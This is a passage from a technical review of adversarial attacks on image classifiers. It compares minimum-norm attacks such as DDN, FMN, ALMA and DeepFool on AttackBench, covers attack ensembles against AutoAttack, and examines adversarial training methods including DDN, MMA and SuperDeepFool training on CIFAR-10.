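| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 98.4 | 37.6 | 76.0 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 95.6 | 1.2 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 50.0 | 0.9 | 40.6 |

The means depend heavily on which models the benchmark includes. ALMA has the best or joint-best score on the undefended model and the one trained with extra data, the two most ordinary of the five, but its mean falls behind because of the other three. FAB's low mean comes entirely from the k-winners-take-all network, whose gradients are misleading by design. FAB averages 94% on the other four models, ahead of FMN.

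DeepFool is clearly the least accurate of the six attacks, but it stops early, so a limit of 2,000 passes does not equalize compute. On four of the five models, DeepFool used between 101 and 181 passes. On the undefended model, it finished in about a twelfth of DDN's time. Comparing the two at equal compute would require stopping DDN after about 80 steps, and AttackBench does not report that result.

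DDN's first place also seems to depend on leaving out a step of the published algorithm, the rounding of pixels to 256 levels. The benchmark lists two versions from Adversarial Library, "DDN" and "DDN-NQ", where NQ presumably stands for "no quantisation". DDN-NQ matches Foolbox's version at 92.9%. Plain DDN averages 88.5%, which would put it behind FMN, and on the confidence-calibrated model it scores 82.4% against 98.0% for DDN-NQ. This supports the earlier suspicion that rounding explains some of DDN's weak results, including those on ImageNet. It could also explain the poor figures in the SuperDeepFool paper, if the experiments there used a version that rounds.

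### Faults in the code

In several cases, the implementation mattered as much as the choice of attack. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, AutoPGD scored 90.9% with its developers' code but about 26% with the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. That version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it uses up its passes before reaching small values of ε. In ℓ2 on ImageNet, the developers' code scored 36.2% and Adversarial Library's version scored 95.9%, mainly because the developers' code used a cross-entropy loss while Adversarial Library used a scaled difference of logits.

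FMN's ℓ2 version in Foolbox averages 54% over the five CIFAR-10 models, far below the 90.8% of the version in the table. Cinà and colleagues do not explain that gap. They did find outright bugs elsewhere:

- Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch if a label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes during its projection.
- The original code for the Brendel and Bethge attack crashes unless every starting image is already misclassified.

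Some of the benchmark's own numbers also look wrong. On the undefended model, Torchattacks' AutoPGD made one forward pass and no backward pass, and was credited with success on 5.2% of images, roughly the share that such a model misclassifies without any attack. The formula should give it a score of about zero, but the published score is 66.2%, almost the same as DeepFool's. The benchmark evidently counted failures differently from its formula, so the scores of attacks with low success rates are best ignored. This should have little effect on the scores of DDN, FMN, ALMA and DeepFool, which all succeeded on at least 92% of images on every model.

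### Combining attacks under a fixed number of queries

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, because different attacks find the smallest distance on different images. Scionis and colleagues therefore asked which combination of attacks gives the best result for a given number of queries, again counting forward and backward passes. For each image, they take the smallest distance found by any attack in the pool. They call these distances the attack frontier and score an ensemble by how close it comes to them.

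They first ran every attack in the pool on 17 models, with up to 1,000 queries per run, and recorded the best distance every ten queries. A greedy algorithm then built the ensemble from these records. At each stage, it compares every way of giving one attack more queries and picks the one with the largest gain in score per added query. If 200 more queries for one attack would add 0.6 points and 500 for another would add 1.0, it picks the first, which gains 0.003 points per query against 0.002. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend it later.

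In ℓ2, the 4,000 queries were split among ALMA (1,000), PDGD (1,400) and two versions of APGDmin (1,600 in total). ALMA's large share is less surprising than its AttackBench average suggests, because most of the models here are ordinary adversarially trained networks, on which it does well, and the other attacks can succeed where it fails.

DDN and FMN received none of the budget at any of the three levels. An attack that comes a close second on every image adds nothing to an ensemble, so a zero does not mean that the attack is weak. Scionis and colleagues also took their attacks from Adversarial Library with default settings, so their DDN was probably the version that rounds. The pool did not include DeepFool or SuperDeepFool, so it is unknown whether a few dozen queries on either would have been a good use of the budget.

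### The ensembles against AutoAttack

The researchers then tested the ensembles on 13 models that had not been used to select them. The table shows the number of models on which each ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, first over the whole robustness curve and then at the usual ε. The last column shows the mean change in robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack, where a negative number means the ensemble was stronger.

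| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 | Usual ε, 12,000 | Change at usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 | −0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | −1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 | +0.2 points |

The ensemble's results were strongest in ℓ2, where the 4,000-query version already matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the usual ε. The gains were largest on ImageNet, where the 12,000-query version lowered one model's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. In ℓ∞, the norm for which most of these models were trained, AutoAttack was slightly better at the ε it was run with.

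The comparison over the whole curve puts AutoAttack at some disadvantage, because Scionis and colleagues ran it at only ten values of ε and joined the points with straight lines. Wherever the real curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. On some models, the differences are small enough for this to matter.

The attacks also differ in how many queries they use. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has fooled the model, so its average at the usual ℓ2 limit ranged from 372 queries per image on a weak model to 7,006 on a strong one. On the strong model, the 4,000-query ensemble used fewer queries than AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy (70.5% against 71.1%). On the weak model, it used more than ten times as many queries and lowered the figure only from 2.2% to 2.0%, but the extra queries also measured robust accuracy at other perturbation sizes.

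### Rankings that depend on ε

The rest of the curve can change which model looks best. One of the CIFAR-10 models was trained against ℓ∞ attacks with extra data, and another against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the first has a robust accuracy of 71.1% under AutoAttack and the second 58.9%. At larger limits the second model has the higher robust accuracy, and the total area under its curve is slightly larger.

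These crossings are why so many CIFAR-10 models change rank in ℓ2 as ε varies. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking, but Scionis and colleagues saw only one ℓ∞ pair swap ranks beyond the usual ε.

They propose ranking models by the area under their curves instead. For each image they take the largest distance that any model achieves, which gives the curve of a hypothetical best defence, and they divide each model's area by the area under that curve. This removes the need to choose ε, but the ranking still depends on the norm, and the CIFAR-10 model that ranks first in ℓ∞ ranks 16th of 20 in ℓ2. An average over all distances may also be the wrong summary for someone who cares only about small perturbations.

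The nested ensembles could save computation when comparing a new defence with an old one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the old model's after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues would reject the new model at once, because more queries can only lower its curve and it would still be below the old model's after 12,000 queries each. This does not quite prove that the new model is less robust, because both curves are upper bounds and a better attack might lower the old model's more.

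### When the whole pool misses

AttackBench and the attack frontier both measure attacks against the best result in a pool, which can be larger than the true minimum. Adding an attack to the pool can also reverse the order of two others whose own results haven't changed. In the three-input example, attack B led attack A by 0.82 to 0.73. If a new attack finds perturbations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, $\epsilon_0$ becomes 0.7 and the available credit becomes 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7. Attack A's credit of 0.4 then gives it a score of 0.57, and attack B's credit of 0.3 gives it a score of 0.43.

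A large pool of attacks is less likely to share an error only if its attacks fail on different images. Nearly all the attacks here start at or near the original image and follow gradients. When Carlini and colleagues compared an attack with the exact minimum, it went wrong because the gradient led away from the true solution and random steps did not correct it. An ensemble of such attacks could score 99% against its own frontier even if they all shared this error.

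The k-winners-take-all network is a likely example. The evaluation that reduced a network of this kind to 9% accuracy averaged gradients over 2,000 random points, and a limit of 2,000 passes is too low for even one such average. DDN's 83% on that model is relative to other attacks that may also have failed. Running the whole pool of attacks on networks small enough for an exact solver would show how large the shared error can be, but neither team reports doing this.

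## Using fast attacks to train robust models

Speed matters even more in adversarial training than in evaluation. An evaluator can attack each test image once, but training requires a new attack on every training image in each epoch (pass over the data), because the decision boundary moves whenever the network's weights change.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Ordinary training computes one gradient per image per epoch, or 50,000 in all. The attack adds the following:

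| Attack | Gradients per image | Added gradients per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 50,000 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 500,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | about 46 | 2.3 million |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 5 million |
| Carlini–Wagner, full | about 36,000 | 1.8 billion |

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the average SuperDeepFool count on a robust CIFAR-10 network. At the speeds Rony and colleagues recorded on their small CIFAR-10 network, attacking the whole training set once would take about four minutes with DDN and 25 hours with the Carlini and Wagner attack. Thirty epochs would take two hours with DDN and a month with the Carlini and Wagner attack.

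One-step attacks need even less computation, but training on them can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a Wide ResNet trained with FGSM had 61.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, but 0% at 10/255. Accuracy on unperturbed images stays high when this happens, so measuring it does not reveal the failure. Rony and colleagues describe the cause as a degenerate solution in which the network's gradients lead only to easy adversarial examples, which then have little influence on training. Training with two modified one-step attacks avoided the collapse and gave robust accuracies of 22.5% and 25.9% at 10/255.

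### The nearest adversarial example or the worst one

PGD training searches within a ball of fixed radius ε for the perturbation with the highest loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. DDN training instead uses the nearest adversarial example, and shortens the perturbation to a chosen maximum length if it is longer.

The two-pixel classifier, with score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.5$, shows how PGD and DDN training differ. The input (0.5, 0.5) is 0.2 from the boundary. With perturbations capped at 0.4, PGD training uses the point (0.26, 0.18), where the score is −1 and the cross-entropy loss is 1.31. DDN training stops at the boundary, where the score is 0 and the loss is 0.69. For the input (0.9, 0.9), which is 0.76 from the boundary, both methods use the same point, which is 0.4 away and still correctly classified. The methods therefore differ only on inputs less than 0.4 from the boundary.

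Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, give a theoretical reason to prefer the nearest example. Let $d$ be the distance from an image to the boundary, $\delta^*$ the minimal perturbation, and $m$ the margin between the logits, as before. For a smooth network with a unique minimal perturbation, the gradient of the ℓ2 distance with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, d = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, m(x+\delta^*)}{\|\nabla_x\, m(x+\delta^*)\|_2}.$$

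So a small change to the weights that raises the true class's score at the nearest boundary point also moves the boundary away from the input. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, which contradicts the paper's own conclusion.) In the two-pixel example, changing the constant from −2.5 to −2.4 raises the score by 0.1. The gradient with respect to the pixels has length 5, so the distance should grow by 0.1/5 = 0.02, and it does, from 0.2 to 0.22.

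Training at a point beyond the boundary has no such guarantee. Suppose the score at distance $r$ from an image is $1 - r$, so the boundary is at 1, and training uses a radius of 2, where the score is −1. An update that changes the score to $0.4 - 0.5r$ raises it to −0.6 at that radius but moves the boundary closer to the image, from 1 to 0.8. Ding and colleagues prove that fixed-radius training raises a lower bound on the distance to the boundary when the radius is smaller than that distance, but raises only an upper bound when the radius is larger.

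The argument assumes that the attack finds the true minimal perturbation, which none of these attacks can guarantee.

### DeepFool fine-tuning

In the DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs, using only adversarial images with DeepFool's approximately minimal perturbations and halving the learning rate. They reused the same perturbed images in every epoch, which saves computation, but the images no longer match the network's decision boundary after the first updates.

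Fine-tuning on DeepFool images raised the average perturbation needed to fool the networks by about 50% on MNIST and 40% on NIN, the larger CIFAR-10 network. It also slightly improved accuracy on unperturbed images. NIN's test error was 11.2%, compared with 11.5% after five extra epochs on clean images. Fine-tuning on FGSM images raised NIN's test error to 21.2% and made some networks less robust.

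Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by two and by three before fine-tuning, and the resulting networks were less robust than those fine-tuned with the original perturbations. A magnified perturbation can make a handwritten 1 look like a 7, and fine-tuning then trains the network to classify the altered image as a 1.

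They measured the gains with DeepFool itself, so the percentages are unreliable. On MNIST, DeepFool overestimated the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of 1.6 on Rony and colleagues' undefended network and 2.9 on their PGD-trained one. That difference alone could produce an apparent gain of about 75%. The fine-tuned networks may well have been more robust, but we can't tell by how much from this experiment.

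### The DDN-trained models

Rony and colleagues ran 100 steps of DDN on every training image, capping the perturbation's L2 norm at 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. They trained the MNIST network this way for all 50 epochs. For CIFAR-10, they first trained a Wide ResNet (WRN-28-10) on clean images for 200 epochs, then on images perturbed by DDN for 30. Those last 30 epochs took about 150 million gradient computations, 15 times as many as the first 200.

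The resulting models classified 99.01% of clean MNIST images and 89.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 98.53% and 87.3% for the PGD-trained models from Madry and colleagues. The DDN-trained models were also more robust in ℓ2, as described earlier, but part of that lead probably comes from training and testing in the same norm rather than from using the nearest adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues list Madry and colleagues' models for both datasets as trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and Rony and colleagues seem to have used the same models.

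The CIFAR-10 model's robustness has held up well under later attacks. The table gives its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, by Rony and colleagues | 67.9% | 1,000 |
| Best of three attacks, by Rony and colleagues | 67.6% | 1,000 |
| AutoAttack, by its developers | 66.44% | 10,000 |
| AutoAttack, by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | 67.5% | 1,000 |
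| FMN, by Pintor and colleagues | 65.5% | 1,000 |

The third row comes from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack. It also shows a much larger drop for JEM-10, a randomised defence, from a reported 47.6% to 9.9% in ℓ∞.

FMN's figure is the lowest, but the 0.9-point gap between it and AutoAttack is too small to show that FMN is the stronger attack. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 66% has a standard error of 1.5 points. The two AutoAttack rows also differ by about a point, probably because they cover different images.

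One much lower figure should be treated with more caution. In the AutoAttack++ comparison, the attack reduced the fifth network's accuracy to 62.5%. This network is probably the DDN-trained model from the AutoAttack paper, since both have a clean accuracy of 89.05%, although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite a different source for it. If the networks are the same and the 62.5% figure is correct, the original evaluation overstated the model's robustness by about five points.

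### Training with SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained the same kind of network on SuperDeepFool's perturbations and compared it with the one trained on DDN's. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for 1,000 images.

| Test | DDN-trained | SuperDeepFool-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| ℓ2, 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
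| ℓ2, 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| ℓ∞, 6/255 | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% |
| ℓ∞, 10/255 | 17.6% | 25.4% |

The SuperDeepFool-trained model is better in every row, but the ℓ2 results look odd. Its accuracy falls by 11.6 points between 0.4 and 0.5 and then by only 4.2 points between 0.5 and 0.6, while the DDN-trained model loses between five and six points at each step. Nothing obvious explains why so many images would have a boundary between 0.4 and 0.5, so one of the figures may be wrong. The lead at the usual limit of 0.5 is only 0.6 points, well within sampling error.

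Minimum-norm attacks show a larger difference. Across five attacks, the smallest median perturbation was 1.01 for the SuperDeepFool-trained model and 0.71 for the DDN-trained one. FMN gave 1.43 for both, so an evaluator using only FMN would have seen no difference.

The two models' training differed in more than the attack. Both had 200 epochs of clean training, but the SuperDeepFool model then had 60 epochs of adversarial training with a cap of 2.6, while the DDN model had 30 epochs with a cap of 1. Either difference could account for some of the extra robustness, especially at larger distances. The total computation was probably similar, since 60 epochs at 46 gradients per image come to 138 million gradients. Training both models with the same cap and number of epochs would isolate the effect of the attack.

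Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also measured input curvature, using the largest second derivative of the network's output in any direction. It averaged 600 for a normally trained network, 2.86 for the DDN-trained one and 0.73 for the SuperDeepFool-trained one. Curvature fell partly because the gradients shrank too, from 9.54 to 0.91 and 0.38. Dividing each image's curvature by its gradient length corrects for this and gives averages of 74, 4.3 and 1.7.

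The lower curvature may help explain why DeepFool was more accurate on the DDN-trained network than on the undefended one, although the networks with pooling layers showed the opposite pattern.

### MMA training: a different distance for every image

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, from Ding and colleagues, turns the distance to the boundary into the training objective. ("Margin" here means this distance, not a difference between logits.) For each correctly classified image, it tries to reduce

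$$\max(0,\ d_{\max} - d(x)).$$

An image closer to the boundary than $d_{\max}$ therefore contributes to this term until its distance reaches that value. The network trains normally, without a perturbation, on images it already misclassifies.

To estimate $d(x)$, Ding and colleagues run PGD at a starting radius and then search along the resulting direction for the boundary. They use the distance they find as that image's starting radius in the next epoch. They mention that DDN could replace this attack.

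Training only on boundary points made the loss so flat around the images that PGD, which the training relied on to find those points, became worse at finding them. Ding and colleagues corrected this by giving the loss on clean images a third of the total weight.

They then used 1,000-step DDN to track the distances of 500 CIFAR-10 training images from the decision boundary. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary for a network trained with PGD at a fixed ℓ2 radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% for an MMA network with $d_{\max} = 3$. In the PGD network, some easy images were even further than 2.5 from the boundary while many hard ones were almost on it, as the theory about training radii larger than an image's distance would suggest.

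MMA is also less sensitive to its main setting. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. The number after each method is its radius or $d_{\max}$ in pixel levels. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with separate terms for accuracy and robustness.

| Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| PGD-16 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
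| PGD-24 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| MMA-12 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| MMA-32 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 | 3.6 |

PGD training with a radius of 24 left accuracy at about the level of guessing. Increasing the radius gradually over the first 50 epochs avoided this and gave 58.4% clean accuracy. MMA still worked with $d_{\max}$ set to 32, a distance at which none of these networks is robust. At the usual limit of 8/255, though, MMA was only slightly better than ordinary PGD training and almost six points behind TRADES.

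The AutoAttack paper lists an ℓ2 MMA model with 66.09% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.5, close to the 66.18% that Ding and colleagues reported. Ding and colleagues' evaluation was unusually thorough, with 260 PGD runs per image, most of them transferred from other models. The MMA model came within half a percentage point of the DDN-trained one despite its narrower network.

### Against the leading ℓ2 models

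Neither model is close to the current leaders. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 20 models in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ2 ranking, with an average robust accuracy of 76.4%. The top model has a robust accuracy of 87.3% and a clean accuracy of 95.5%, about 21 and six points higher than the DDN-trained model. The SuperDeepFool-trained model, at 68.1% robust accuracy, would also be well below average. The gap may be even larger, because the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024.

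The gap does not mean that minimum-norm adversarial examples are worse to train on, because the leading model is also a much larger network (WRN-70-16) and uses MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's internal features after training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they were comparing attacks within plain adversarial training, not trying to build the most robust model, although they claim state-of-the-art robustness to minimal perturbations in their abstract. They leave combining SuperDeepFool with stronger training methods such as TRADES to future research. It will remain unclear whether minimum-norm examples could improve today's best models until someone changes only the attack in a leading training recipe.
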